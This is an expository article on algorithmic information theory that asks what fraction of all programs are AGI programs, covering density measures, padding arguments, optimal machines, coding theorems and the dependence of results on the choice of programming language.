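# How rare AGI programs are among all programs, and how intelligence scores depend on the programming language

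## Programs, languages and what it means for AGI programs to be rare

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means software that can handle most intellectual tasks about as well as a person can, as opposed to software for one job such as playing chess. Such software is a program, and a program is a finite string of bits, so one can ask what share of all strings of a given length are capable general agents. The tools for answering come from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s and which measures an object by the length of the programs that produce it. The answer depends on the programming language, how capable an agent must be to qualify, and how one counts, so a claim that AGI programs are rare needs to specify all three.

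### Programs and the machines that run them

A string of bits does nothing until some machine interprets it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, write the interpreter as a function $U(p, x)$, which takes a program $p$ and an input $x$ and returns an output. Some pairs produce no output, because $p$ is gibberish or runs forever. The interpreter is universal if, for every function a computer can compute, some program $p$ makes $U$ compute it. Python, Java and C are universal, given unlimited memory. So is the abstract machine that Alan Turing described in the 1930s, which reads the description of any other machine from a tape and imitates it. For counting programs, a universal machine and a general-purpose programming language are therefore the same thing. The reference machine is the one used to measure program length.

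All universal languages can compute the same functions, but the number of bits needed to write a given program varies between them. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the idea with a string of a trillion zeros. The 17-character Python program `print("0"*10**12)` produces that string, so at eight bits per character, the string's complexity in Python is at most 136 bits.

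A record of a trillion coin tosses is just as long and almost certainly has no such short program. This is because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits. An object's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits the difference between two machines to a constant that does not depend on the object. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity for every object, because it would have to determine which shorter candidate programs halt.

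### Agents, environments and policies

Some programs, such as one that prints zeros, are not agents. Legg and Hutter take their model of an agent from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from rewards. The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. This produces a history $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$. A policy is a rule that maps every possible history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment is a rule that maps every possible history to probabilities over the next observation and reward. The agent's only built-in aim is to collect reward, so changing the environment is enough to give it a new task.

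In their example, the Two Coins Game, someone tosses two 50-cent coins. The player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds. With badly biased coins, that policy can do poorly, and a player who keeps a tally and adapts will beat it. The "general" in AGI refers to this ability to adapt, over a far wider range of environments.

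Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes a policy, or agent function, from an agent program. The function specifies which action follows each sequence of perceptions, and the program is the code that implements the function on a particular machine. Many programs implement the same function, because anyone can add a line of code that never runs. *The Universe of Minds* (2014) treats minds as the subset of programs that are intelligent when suitably embodied. It concludes that a unique number can represent each mind, since a bit string is a number in binary. But if a mind is a way of behaving, many numbers represent the same mind, so counting programs would count the same mind many times.

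### Two ways to measure a fraction

The most direct measure is program density. Let $A$ be a class of programs. Its density at length $k$ is

$$\phi_k(A) = \frac{\text{number of programs in } A \text{ of length at most } k}{\text{number of all programs of length at most } k}.$$

Marklund and colleagues define density by output, as the share of programs that print a member of a given set. They use it in a theorem that limits how much probability a simple distribution can place on a rare set. Their version suits programs that write out an agent instead of acting as one. In both versions, every string counts as a program in the denominator, including strings that crash or never halt. For bit strings, the denominator is $2^{k+1}-1$, and more than half of those strings have length exactly $k$, so density depends mostly on the longest programs allowed.

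Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, which is $2^{26}$ or about 67 million bits. It can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. They remark that far fewer of these play legal chess, but don't estimate how many.

The other measure is coin-flip probability, which is the probability that the reference machine runs a program in $A$ when it reads its program one bit at a time and a fair coin supplies the bits. The machine has to detect when the program is complete, so no program may be the beginning of another. Such a set of programs is called prefix-free. *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations* (2015) shows how to encode small Turing machines this way. The opening bits, up to the first 0, give the number of internal states $n$, which determines how many bits must follow.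 There are $(4n+2)^{2n}$ machines with $n$ states, so there are 10,000 with two states, and 14 bits are enough to pick one of them.

A coin produces a particular program of length $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The coin-flip probability of a class is the sum of these terms over its members:

$$P(A) = \sum_{p \in A} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs tend to dominate the total.

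A toy language shows how much the two measures can differ. It has eight programs, all of which play the Two Coins Game, and it is much too weak to be universal.

| Program | What it guesses | Share of rounds won (fair coins) | Coin-flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 100 | always 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 101 | always 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1100 | 0, 1, 2 in rotation | 1/3 | 1/16 |
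| 1101 | whatever came up last time | 3/8 | 1/16 |
| 1110 | 0 and 2 alternately | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 11110 | 0 and 1 alternately | 3/8 | 1/32 |
| 11111 | nothing | 0 | 1/32 |

Here, a program counts as good if it wins at least half its rounds. Only one of the eight valid programs is good, but a machine fed random bits runs it half the time because its code is the single bit 0. If the language's designer swaps the codes 0 and 11111, good programs are still one in eight, but their coin-flip probability drops from 1/2 to 1/32.

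The density formula also counts invalid strings in its denominator. With $k = 5$ there are 63 strings, only eight of them valid, and the density of good programs is 1/63. With $k = 10$ it is 1/2,047. Density falls toward zero on every prefix-free machine, including universal ones, because the terms $2^{-|p|}$ over all valid programs add up to at most 1, so valid programs become rarer among the strings as length grows. A fall to zero for this reason is not evidence about intelligence. Density is the more natural measure for languages in which the end of the file marks the end of the program, while coin-flip probability is more natural for machines whose programs mark their own end.

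### What has to be fixed first

The fraction of AGI programs is undefined without a language, a length (for density), a performance threshold and a time limit. The earlier toy language example showed how the language and the length affect the fraction, but the threshold is harder to specify.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They regard intelligence as a continuum and see no need to set an exact threshold, which is reasonable because they ask how AI might develop beyond the human level. The threshold matters more when estimating what fraction of programs are AGI, because raising it can only remove programs from the count, and nobody knows how steeply the count falls.

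Majumdar (2026) takes a stricter view in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that "AGI" is undefined without a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computation, memory and time. He argues that "human level" does not specify these, because people differ and there is no standard list of tasks. Even if he is right, human scores can still be used to set the threshold for AGI, as long as the definition states which people and which tasks.

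An AGI program, then, is a program that, run as an agent, performs above a stated level across a wide range of environments within a stated time limit. In symbols close to Majumdar's, $p$ is an AGI program if

$$\Pr_{\mu \sim D}\big[\,V(p, \mu, t) \ge \theta\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $D$ is the distribution over environments $\mu$, $V(p,\mu,t)$ is the expected reward of $p$ in $\mu$ when it may use at most $t$ steps of computation per action, $\theta$ is the required score, and $\delta$ is the share of environments in which a program may fail. Majumdar shows that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, by moving weight onto tasks where it fails. Under the definition above, this can happen only to programs whose success rate is close to the required minimum. If the minimum is 90%, a program that succeeds in 95% of environments still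 qualifies after any shift that moves less than 5% of the probability.

### Why the time limit matters

Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that always finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. The function it computes is computable, meaning that some program eventually returns the answer, but it is not feasible. They call a function feasible if the available machine can produce each action on time, and they point out that the feasible agent functions are a much smaller set than the computable ones.

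The gap is just as wide for general agents. Consider a program that lists every program up to 1,000 bits as a hypothesis about its environment, runs each one for a very long but finite time, discards those that contradict the history so far, and gives the shorter remaining ones more weight. It then searches all sequences of future actions for the one with the highest expected reward. This is a cut-down version of AIXI, an idealised agent that does the same with all computable environments and that no computer can run exactly. The program's code would be short, probably a few pages, but it would have to run about $2 \times 10^{301}$ hypotheses before its first action. Genewein and colleagues say that with such brute-force approximations, even linear gains in intelligence require very rapidly growing amounts of computation.

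A program like this and its many variants very probably qualify as AGI programs if there is no time limit, but none of them qualifies under a limit that a physical computer could meet. The limit therefore affects both the fraction of programs that are AGI programs and the length of the shortest one, which may be far greater if the program has to act in reasonable time. The effect of a given limit also depends on the machine, since one step on one machine may take many on another.

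A limit on steps also makes it easier to determine which programs are AGIs. Majumdar argues that no algorithm can certify AGI status correctly for every program. His argument follows Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. But the theorem applies to programs with no limit on running time. If the tests are a finite list of fixed-length episodes and each action has a step limit, a tester can settle each case by running the program. For most program lengths of interest, there are too many programs to test them all in practice, though it is possible in principle.

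### Three claims that are easy to confuse

With the class and the time limit fixed, "AGI programs are rare" can still mean any of these:

- **Small at a given length.** In one language, at one stated length $k$, the density $\phi_k(A)$ is below some small number.
- **Tending to zero with length.** In one language, $\phi_k(A)$ gets as close to zero as one likes as $k$ grows.
- **Small in every language.** The fraction is below some small number whichever universal machine does the interpreting.

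The fraction of programs that are AGI programs can be small without tending to zero as programs get longer. For example, a language could run one fixed AGI program whenever a file opens with a certain 40 bits, ignoring the rest of the file. If no other file in that language runs an AGI program, the fraction is about one in a trillion at every length of 40 bits or more. A fraction that tends to zero also need not be small at any length people care about. It could be one in ten at every length that would fit on a real computer and start to decline only beyond that. Coin-flip probability is a single number for each machine and does not depend on $k$, so it can be small on one machine or on every machine, but it cannot tend to zero with length.

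The claim about every language is different in kind, because the designer of a language decides what each string does. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that one can build "pathological" languages in which a very elaborate object has the shortest program of all. They expect the languages in common use to agree on whether simple distributions lead to outcomes people would value, but they leave open whether there is a deeper reason for the agreement. The claim "small in every language that people use" is therefore weaker than the universal one and harder to state precisely.

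None of the three is a measure of how hard AGI is to build. Programs that play legal chess are presumably a tiny share of the programs that fit in 8 megabytes, but programmers can write them because they don't pick programs at random.

Formal intelligence scores also depend on the choice of language. The Legg-Hutter score sums an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighting each environment by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its Kolmogorov complexity on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes the complexities and therefore the weights, so the same agent can get a different score.

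## What can be proved about the fraction in a single language

In a single language, the share of programs that are AGI might shrink toward zero, level off or keep fluctuating as programs get longer. For each language in a large family, the share provably does not tend to zero if at least one AGI program exists, though it can still be extremely small.

### The padding argument

Take an AGI program $p$ of $L$ bits, in a language whose interpreter stops reading at the end of $p$ and ignores whatever follows. Perl and Ruby come close, since both have a marker, `__END__`, after which the rest of the file has no effect on the program. Every string that begins with $p$ then behaves exactly as $p$ does. Of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$, $2^{n-L}$ begin with $p$, so at least $2^{-L}$ of all $n$-bit programs are AGI programs, for every $n \ge L$. For programs of length up to $n$, the density satisfies

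$$\phi_n(A) \ge \frac{2^{n-L+1}-1}{2^{n+1}-1},$$

and the right-hand side starts just above $2^{-(L+1)}$ at $n = L$ and climbs toward $2^{-L}$.

Suppose, for illustration, that $L$ is 10,000 bits (1,250 bytes, or less than a page of code). The floor is then $2^{-10{,}000}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-3011}$. A computer that had tested a trillion random programs a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than $10^{30}$, so it would almost certainly have found none of the padded copies. But the floor is the same for million-bit programs as for billion-bit ones, so the number of AGI programs grows without bound as program length increases, and at a million bits it is at least $2^{990{,}000}$.

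The floor counts only the padded copies of one program, and other AGI programs raise the share above it. If a program's own bits always determine where it ends, a string that begins with a complete AGI program is still an AGI program no matter how many bits follow. The share among $n$-bit strings then never falls as $n$ grows, and it converges to the coin-flip probability of the class. In the toy language of the previous section, a string with surplus bits counted as invalid, which is why density and coin-flip probability differed so much.

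In Python, by contrast, almost every long random file is an error, because Python checks the grammar of the whole file before running any of it, and a comment sign hides random text only until the next line break. The share of programs that run at all therefore goes to zero as files get longer, and the share of AGI programs goes to zero with it, for reasons that, as with the prefix-free machines, have nothing to do with intelligence.

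### Optimal and effectively optimal machines

A result that covers more than particular languages needs a general condition on how efficiently a language describes things. *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2016) uses two such conditions. A machine $U$ is optimal if, for every other machine $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that each output's shortest program on $U$ is at most $c$ bits longer than its shortest program on $V$. It is effectively optimal if, in addition, an algorithm that always halts can translate each $V$-program into a $U$-program that does the same thing and is at most $c$ bits longer. The second condition comes from the mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr.

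The two conditions look almost the same, but the two kinds of machine differ because some $V$-programs never halt. On an optimal machine, one can translate a $V$-program that halts by running it and then searching for a short enough $U$-program with the same output. If the $V$-program never halts, this procedure never finishes.

Effectively optimal machines are easy to build. Given a numbering of all machines, one such machine $U$ runs program $x$ on machine number $m$ when its input is $m$ with every bit doubled, followed by 01 and then $x$. For machine number 101, the header is 11001101, so each of that machine's programs becomes eight bits longer on $U$. *Short lists with short programs for functions* (Vereshchagin, 2014) gives the same construction for programs that take inputs, which suits agents because a policy is a function from histories to actions.

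Padding now occurs without being designed in. One of the numbered machines ignores its program and always produces the same output $y$, or always follows the same policy. If its number has $j$ bits, its header has $2j+2$ bits, and every string that starts with that header produces $y$. Therefore, at least a fraction $2^{-(2j+2)}$ of all longer programs produce $y$.

By Schnorr's isomorphism theorem, the same holds for every effectively optimal machine. For any two such machines, $U$ and $U'$, there is a computable one-to-one pairing of all $U$-programs with all $U'$-programs, in which paired programs do the same thing and differ in length by at most some constant $c$. If at least a fraction $s$ of the $U$-programs of up to $n-c$ bits produce $y$, there are at least $s(2^{n-c+1}-1)$ of them. Their partners are all different, produce $y$, and have at most $n$ bits, so they make up at least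 about $s \cdot 2^{-c}$ of the $U'$-programs of up to $n$ bits. With $s = 2^{-10}$ and $c = 20$, the fraction on $U'$ is at least about one in a billion for every sufficiently large $n$.

The same reasoning applies to policies, because Schnorr also proved his theorem for numbered lists of functions. A class of policies is at least as common as any one policy in it, so a positive fraction of programs produce AGI behaviour on every effectively optimal machine.

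The pairing preserves what a program computes but not how fast it runs. For example, a machine that waits one step per bit of its program before each action is still effectively optimal. But under a fixed step limit, every sufficiently long program on it is too slow, so the share of AGI programs falls to zero. The theorem is therefore about AGI behaviour with no time limit. The padding argument still works under a time limit, provided that the interpreter spends no time on the padding.

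### Why one output can die out while a class survives

Optimality alone does not guarantee that an output has many programs of the same length. In Proposition 2.8(b), Bienvenu and colleagues construct an optimal machine on which no two programs of equal length have the same output. They start from an ordinary optimal machine and run all its $n$-bit programs in parallel. When one halts, the new machine assigns its output to the first free $n$-bit string, unless some $n$-bit string already has that output. Each output's shortest program has the same length on both machines, so the new machine is also optimal.

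On this machine, an output has at most one program per length and therefore at most $n+1$ programs of up to $n$ bits. Its share is at most $(n+1)/(2^{n+1}-1)$. At $n = 100$ this bound is about $4 \times 10^{-29}$, and each further bit roughly halves it. The machine cannot be effectively optimal, because every output keeps a constant share on an effectively optimal machine. It is also impractical to program, because it may have to simulate all $2^{10{,}000}$ programs of 10,000 bits to find out what a given string of that length does.

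The total share of AGI programs on this machine may not tend to zero, because many different programs qualify as AGIs, and infinitely many shares that each tend to zero can have a sum that does not.

For most classes of interest, the fraction of programs that output a member provably stays above a positive constant. Suppose an algorithm can list infinitely many different members of a class, $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$ A simple machine could read its program as a number $i$ and print $x_i$, so its program for $x_i$ would be about $\log_2 i$ bits long. An optimal machine then has a program of at most $\log_2 i + c$ bits for $x_i$, where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $i$. So roughly $2^{n-c}$ members have a program of at most $n$ bits, and these programs are all different because their outputs are. Programs for members of the class therefore make up at least about $2^{-c}$ of all programs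 of at most $n$ bits, on every optimal machine, including the one in Proposition 2.8(b).

If any AGI program exists, the texts of AGI programs form such a class, since one can append any comment to a working one. The argument also works without counting programs that differ only in their comments. For each string $y$, let the policy $g_y$ act as some fixed AGI does, except that after one particular history, too long for any test to include, it spells out $y$ in its actions. These policies all differ from each other, all count as AGIs, and $g_y$ takes only a constant number of bits more than $y$ to describe. Hence, on any optimal numbering of policies, the AGI class keeps a positive share even if no policy occurs twice at the same length. This again ignores time limits.

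The same reasoning shows which languages escape. The strings as a whole are a listable class, so on an optimal machine a constant share of programs must halt with some output. In Python and on prefix-free machines, the share of valid programs tends to zero, so neither is optimal in this sense. (Prefix-free machines can be optimal compared with one another, which is the sense that matters for coin-flip probability.)

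### A large share requires a short program

The results so far give only lower bounds: if an AGI program of $L$ bits exists, the share of AGI programs is at least around $2^{-L}$. Could the true share be far larger because there are a vast number of long AGI programs, even if there are no short ones?

For a single object the answer is no, by the coding theorem. On a prefix-free universal machine, let $P(x)$ be the coin-flip probability of the output $x$. Then

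$$K(x) = -\log_2 P(x) + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an error that stays below a constant for all $x$. Half of this is obvious, since the shortest program alone contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to $P(x)$. The other half is the surprising one. As *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) puts the point, an object may owe a high probability to many long descriptions, but then it must have a short one too. Banerjee (2026), in *A Geometric Coding Theorem*, gives it in numbers: if $k$ programs of length $n$ produce $x$, then some program of about $n - \log_2 k$ bits also does, up to a constant. With $2^{900}$ programs of 1,000 bits each, there is one of about 100 bits.

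The proof constructs the short program by running all programs in parallel and keeping, for each object, a running total of the probability of the halted programs that output it. Whenever an object's total passes $2^{-k}$ for a new $k$, the procedure reserves a codeword of $k+1$ bits for that object. The codewords reserved for $x$ use at most $P(x)$ of the available space, and the probabilities of all objects add up to at most 1, so there is always room for the next codeword. The short program for $x$ consists of its shortest codeword and a fixed decoder that repeats the procedure to find which object the codeword was reserved for.

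AGI programs are a class, though, and a class might be probable while each of its members is very improbable. Epstein and Levin (2011), in *Sets Have Simple Members*, proved that this can happen only in a peculiar case. For a finite set $D$ of strings,

$$\min_{x \in D} K(x) \lesssim -\log_2 M(D) + I(D : \mathcal{H}).$$

Here $M(D)$ is the probability that a machine fed random bits outputs some member of $D$. The sequence $\mathcal{H}$ records which programs halt, and $I(D:\mathcal{H})$ is the number of bits that access to $\mathcal{H}$ would save in describing $D$. The sign $\lesssim$ means that the inequality holds up to logarithmic terms. If random bits produce a member of $D$ once in $2^{100}$ tries, and $D$ contains no information about halting, then some member has a program not much longer than 100 bits.

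Epstein and Levin's paper gives an example of the peculiar case. The example uses $\mathcal{H}$ to select, from all 1,000-bit strings, those with no program much shorter than 1,000 bits. A random program outputs one of these fairly often, because it only has to specify the length and then copy 1,000 random bits, yet by construction none of them is simple. This is possible because the set carries about 1,000 bits of information about the halting problem. Epstein and Levin call such sets exotic and argue that no process, random or otherwise, could generate one.

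The proof uses a long list of random strings. Suppose $D$ has probability $2^{-100}$ and looks like a typical draw from some simple distribution over sets. A list of $20 \times 2^{100}$ random strings misses any one set of that probability with chance about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion. So some fixed list misses at most two in a billion of the sets, weighted by the simple distribution, and a search can find such a list. $D$ must contain a string on this list, because any set the list misses is atypical. Pointing to that string takes only about 105 bits. *The EL Theorem* (2019) uses this method with any computable weighting in place of $M$, and *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (2012) recasts the argument as a game between two players.

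Whether the AGI class is exotic depends on its definition. Suppose a finite test with a step limit settles which programs qualify, and let $D$ be the programs of up to $n$ bits that pass. If the test is short, the theorem is hardly needed, because a program that contains the test and searches for the first string to pass it is a short description of an AGI program. The theorem matters when the test is long, such as a terabyte of recorded tasks. The bound then weakens only with the information about halting that the test contains, not with the test's length. Without a step limit, the class could contain a lot of this information.

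For a non-exotic class, the lower and upper bounds nearly match. The coin-flip probability of AGI programs is about $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of the shortest program that is, or prints, an AGI program, so asking how rare AGI programs are is almost the same as asking how short the shortest one is. The match is looser than it looks, however, because a short program that prints an AGI program may first have to search for longer than the age of the universe. Epstein and Levin note that time-limited versions of such results are often much harder to get.

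### Legg's proof that powerful predictors are long

A proof that the shortest AGI program must be long would be valuable. The closest result is a theorem about prediction from Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Legg considers programs, called predictors, that read the first bits of an infinite sequence and predict the next one. A predictor may use unlimited time and memory, and it learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

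Every predictor $p$ has a sequence that defeats it, namely the one in which each bit is the opposite of what $p$ predicts. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of $p$ and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most a constant more complex than $p$. Now suppose that $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. The sequence that defeats $p$ must then have complexity above $n$, and therefore

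$$K(p) > n - c.$$

A predictor that can learn to predict all sequences up to 1,000 bits of complexity needs about 1,000 bits. Legg also shows that this is nearly enough. The predictor stores the number $h$ of programs of up to $n$ bits that generate infinite sequences. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits until $h$ of them have produced enough output, then predicts using the first one that fits the data. Storing $h$ takes about $n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or 1,021 for $n = 1{,}000$.

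Legg extends the result to reinforcement learners, since an agent that chooses actions for their future reward has to predict that reward. It would follow that very powerful agents are long programs. But how much this implies for AGI depends on which sequences an agent has to predict. Legg also proves that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence whose $n$th bit, from some point on, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. The sequences that need a long predictor are therefore ones that no physical process could plausibly generate.

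That short predictor is extremely slow, so we would like to limit the running time of both the predictor and the sequence. Legg observes that his argument still works for measures of complexity that take time into account, because reversing a bit adds almost nothing to the complexity. So for any fast predictor, there is a sequence about as fast and about as complex as the predictor that it fails to predict. This does not give a minimum length for AGI programs as defined here, because the definition allows failure in a fraction $\delta$ of environments, and the sequence that a program fails to predict is a single environment tailored to that program. Legg's theorem would give a minimum length if the definition required success in every environment up to some complexity, but no human achieves that.

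A minimum length would not by itself limit the share either, because there could be very many long predictors. Epstein and Levin's theorem would normally rule that out, but Legg's class looks like one of the exotic ones, because his near-shortest predictor works by storing $h$, which is information about which programs run forever.

### The fraction need not settle down

The fraction of programs with a given property can stay above a positive number and still not converge as program length grows. This has been proved for halting, where Bienvenu and colleagues show that, on every optimal machine, the fraction $\rho_n$ of programs of up to $n$ bits that halt has no limit as $n$ grows.

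Their proof starts from the number $H_n$ of halting programs of up to $n$ bits. Given $H_n$, one can run all these programs until that many have halted, conclude that the rest never will, and so find a string that has no program of $n$ bits or fewer. A short description of $H_n$ would therefore give a short description of this complex string, which is a contradiction, so $H_n$ takes about $n$ bits to describe even when $n$ is known. If a computable sequence of fractions $r_n$ came within $2^{-d}$ of $\rho_n$, about the first $d$ bits of $H_n$ could be computed from $n$, so $d$ cannot be large. Every computable sequence therefore stays at least some fixed distance away from $\rho_n$ for all large $n$. But a computable sequence can sweep repeatedly across the whole interval from 0 to 1, coming arbitrarily close to any given number infinitely often. If $\rho_n$ had a limit, this sequence would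 also come arbitrarily close to $\rho_n$ infinitely often, which is a contradiction, so $\rho_n$ has no limit.

How $\rho_n$ behaves in everyday languages is a separate question. For single policies, a different argument shows that the share of programs following a given policy fails to converge for almost all policies. An effectively optimal machine can be modified so that a program beginning with 0 runs the rest of its bits as before, while all programs of length $n$ beginning with 1 follow the same policy. That policy depends only on $n$, and the schedule assigns each policy to infinitely many lengths. The modified machine is still effectively optimal, and every policy gets at least about a quarter of all programs up to length $n$ for infinitely many $n$. By Schnorr's theorem, each effectively optimal machine therefore has a single $\varepsilon > 0$ that every policy's share reaches infinitely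 often, however complicated the policy.

They cannot all stay there, since the shares at any one length add up to at most 1. At most $2/\varepsilon$ policies, a finite but possibly huge number, can remain at or above $\varepsilon/2$ in the long run. All the others keep dropping below $\varepsilon/2$ and climbing back to $\varepsilon$, so their shares have no limit. *Limit complexities revisited* (Bienvenu, Muchnik and colleagues, 2012) studies the level to which an output's share keeps falling back. Up to a constant factor, this level is the coin-flip probability of the output on a machine that can consult $\mathcal{H}$. The 2016 paper leaves open the corresponding question for functions.

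None of this has practical consequences at realistic lengths. Up to length $N$, the schedule includes at most $N$ different policies, so a typical policy that takes 10,000 bits to describe is first scheduled at a length of around $2^{10{,}000}$ bits. The argument also doesn't prove that the share of the whole AGI class fluctuates on every machine. That share can fluctuate on the modified machine if the schedule alternates between long runs of AGI policies and much longer runs of others.

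### No algorithm can recognise AGI programs by behaviour alone

When the definition sets no time limit, Rice's theorem prevents us from finding the fraction by counting, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour meets the definition. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the simple example that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it computes $n + 1$ from $n$. Majumdar applies the theorem to agents by treating an agent's behaviour as a function that takes a task and a string of random bits and returns the resulting history.

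No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it behaves as an AGI, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Given any program $q$, we can write a new program that first runs $q$ and then, if $q$ halts, acts as some known AGI program does. The new program is an AGI exactly when $q$ halts, because if $q$ runs forever, the new program never acts.

No algorithm can compute the exact fraction at every length, for the same reason. Suppose the test is a finite list of episodes with no time limit. If a program passes, running it will eventually show that it does. If an algorithm could compute the density at every length, we could run all programs up to a given length in parallel until the number that had passed matched the density. We would then know that the remaining programs never pass.

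Approximate recognition also fails. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that on an effectively optimal machine, any algorithm for telling programs that output 0 from programs that output 1 gives a wrong answer, or none, for a share of programs that stays above some positive constant. They construct a large family of programs that each run the algorithm on their own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts. The same construction works with "act as an AGI" and "do nothing" in place of 0 and 1.

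Rice's theorem does not prevent people from proving that a particular program is an AGI. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes this point about traits of machines in general. The theorem also does not apply to questions with a step limit. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which anyone can settle by running the program.

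### Simple distributions and rare classes

People who look for AGI programs do not draw them uniformly from all strings, so a low density might seem irrelevant to them. Proposition 3 of Marklund and colleagues limits how much a different way of drawing can help. Let $q$ be a computable probability distribution, let $C(q)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, and let $Y$ be a random draw from $q$. For a class $X$ of outputs and a binary language, the bound is

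$$\Pr[Y \in X] \le \sup_k \mathbb{E}[\phi_k(X)] \cdot 2^{\,C(q) + 2\log_2 C(q) + c}.$$

The density $\phi_k(X)$ here counts programs that print a member of $X$, and $\sup_k$ is the highest expected density over all lengths. The expectation is needed because $X$ may be random, as long as $Y$ is drawn independently of it. The full proposition also allows for partial information about $X$. If $X$ is a fixed class with a density of at most $2^{-1{,}000}$ at every length, and $q$ has a 100-bit program, then the exponent is about $113 + c$ and the chance of hitting $X$ is at most about $2^{-887+c}$.

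The proof ranks the possible outcomes from most to least probable under $q$. A program of about $\log_2 n + C(q) + 2\log_2 C(q)$ bits can identify the $n$th outcome by computing the ranking and counting to $n$. Each of the top $n$ outcomes therefore has a program of about that length or shorter. If few such programs print a member of $X$, then few of the top $n$ outcomes can be in $X$. This holds for every $n$, and drawing from $q$ is equivalent to choosing an $n$ at random and then picking one of the top $n$ outcomes with equal probability. AI tools supplied key ideas for this proof, according to the acknowledgments.

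Marklund and colleagues want to define what makes an AI agent's performance catastrophic rather than merely disappointing, not to find AGI programs. They measure performance against the value, to the agent's designer, of a world whose course comes from the simplest possible distribution and has no connection to what the designer wants. Their example is the computer game Minecraft, on a grid of a billion cells with 440 types of block. Twelve symbols of Python are enough to describe a uniformly random world, which would almost certainly contain no city worth having. The proposition supports the example's general claim that simple distributions rarely produce the few states people value.

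The $\sup_k$ weakens the bound when it is applied to AGI programs. On an effectively optimal machine, the share of programs that produce any fixed output reaches $\varepsilon$ at some enormous length, so the right-hand side can never be small for a fixed class. Marklund and colleagues largely avoid this because their $X$ is random, so an output that is unusually common at some length is no likelier to belong to $X$. For a fixed class, the problem can be avoided using the proof if $q$ has only $N$ possible outcomes, because the only lengths that matter are then those up to about $\log_2 N + C(q) + 2\log_2 C(q)$, plus a constant. For a distribution over files of up to a megabyte, that is a little over eight million bits, far below the lengths at which a complicated output's share becomes large.

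With that restriction, a procedure that finds AGI programs reliably when their density is $2^{-1{,}000}$ must take nearly 1,000 bits to describe. If the procedure learns from data, its description includes the data. A training run on a large body of text therefore takes far more than 1,000 bits to describe, so the bound does not rule out its success.

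## How a contrived language can make AGI programs common or scarce

In a given language, the share of AGI programs depends mostly on $L$, the length of the shortest one. But both $L$ and the share change with the language. If any AGI program exists, someone can design a universal language in which the share is as close to 0 or 1 as they like.

### The invariance theorem

The usual reason for not worrying about the choice of language is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently between 1964 and 1966. The proof supplies an interpreter, a universal machine $U$ of the kind built in the previous section, whose input starts with a header that gives another machine's number. In *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004), the header for machine number $e$ is $e$ zeros followed by a one.

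Any other machine $V$ has some number $e$. If $p$ is $V$'s shortest program for an object $x$, then $0^e1p$ is a program for $x$ on $U$, and it is $e+1$ bits longer. Therefore

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + e + 1.$$

The number $e$ depends on $V$ but not on $x$. If $V$ can also run $U$'s programs after a fixed header, the same argument gives a bound in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer header.

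The header specifies which machine $U$ imitates, and its length is the interpreter length. Writing $e$ as a row of zeros is wasteful, since machine number 1,000,000 needs a header of 1,000,001 bits, while the doubled-bit header of the previous section would take 42 bits. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) states the theorem without choosing a code, as $K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + K_U(V)$, where $K_U(V)$ is the length of a program that makes $U$ imitate $V$.

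The proof needs a machine that accepts another machine's program unchanged after the header. Not every universal machine does, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* points out. For example, a language that requires every bit to be written twice can still compute anything computable, but all its programs are twice as long, so no constant bounds the difference in length.

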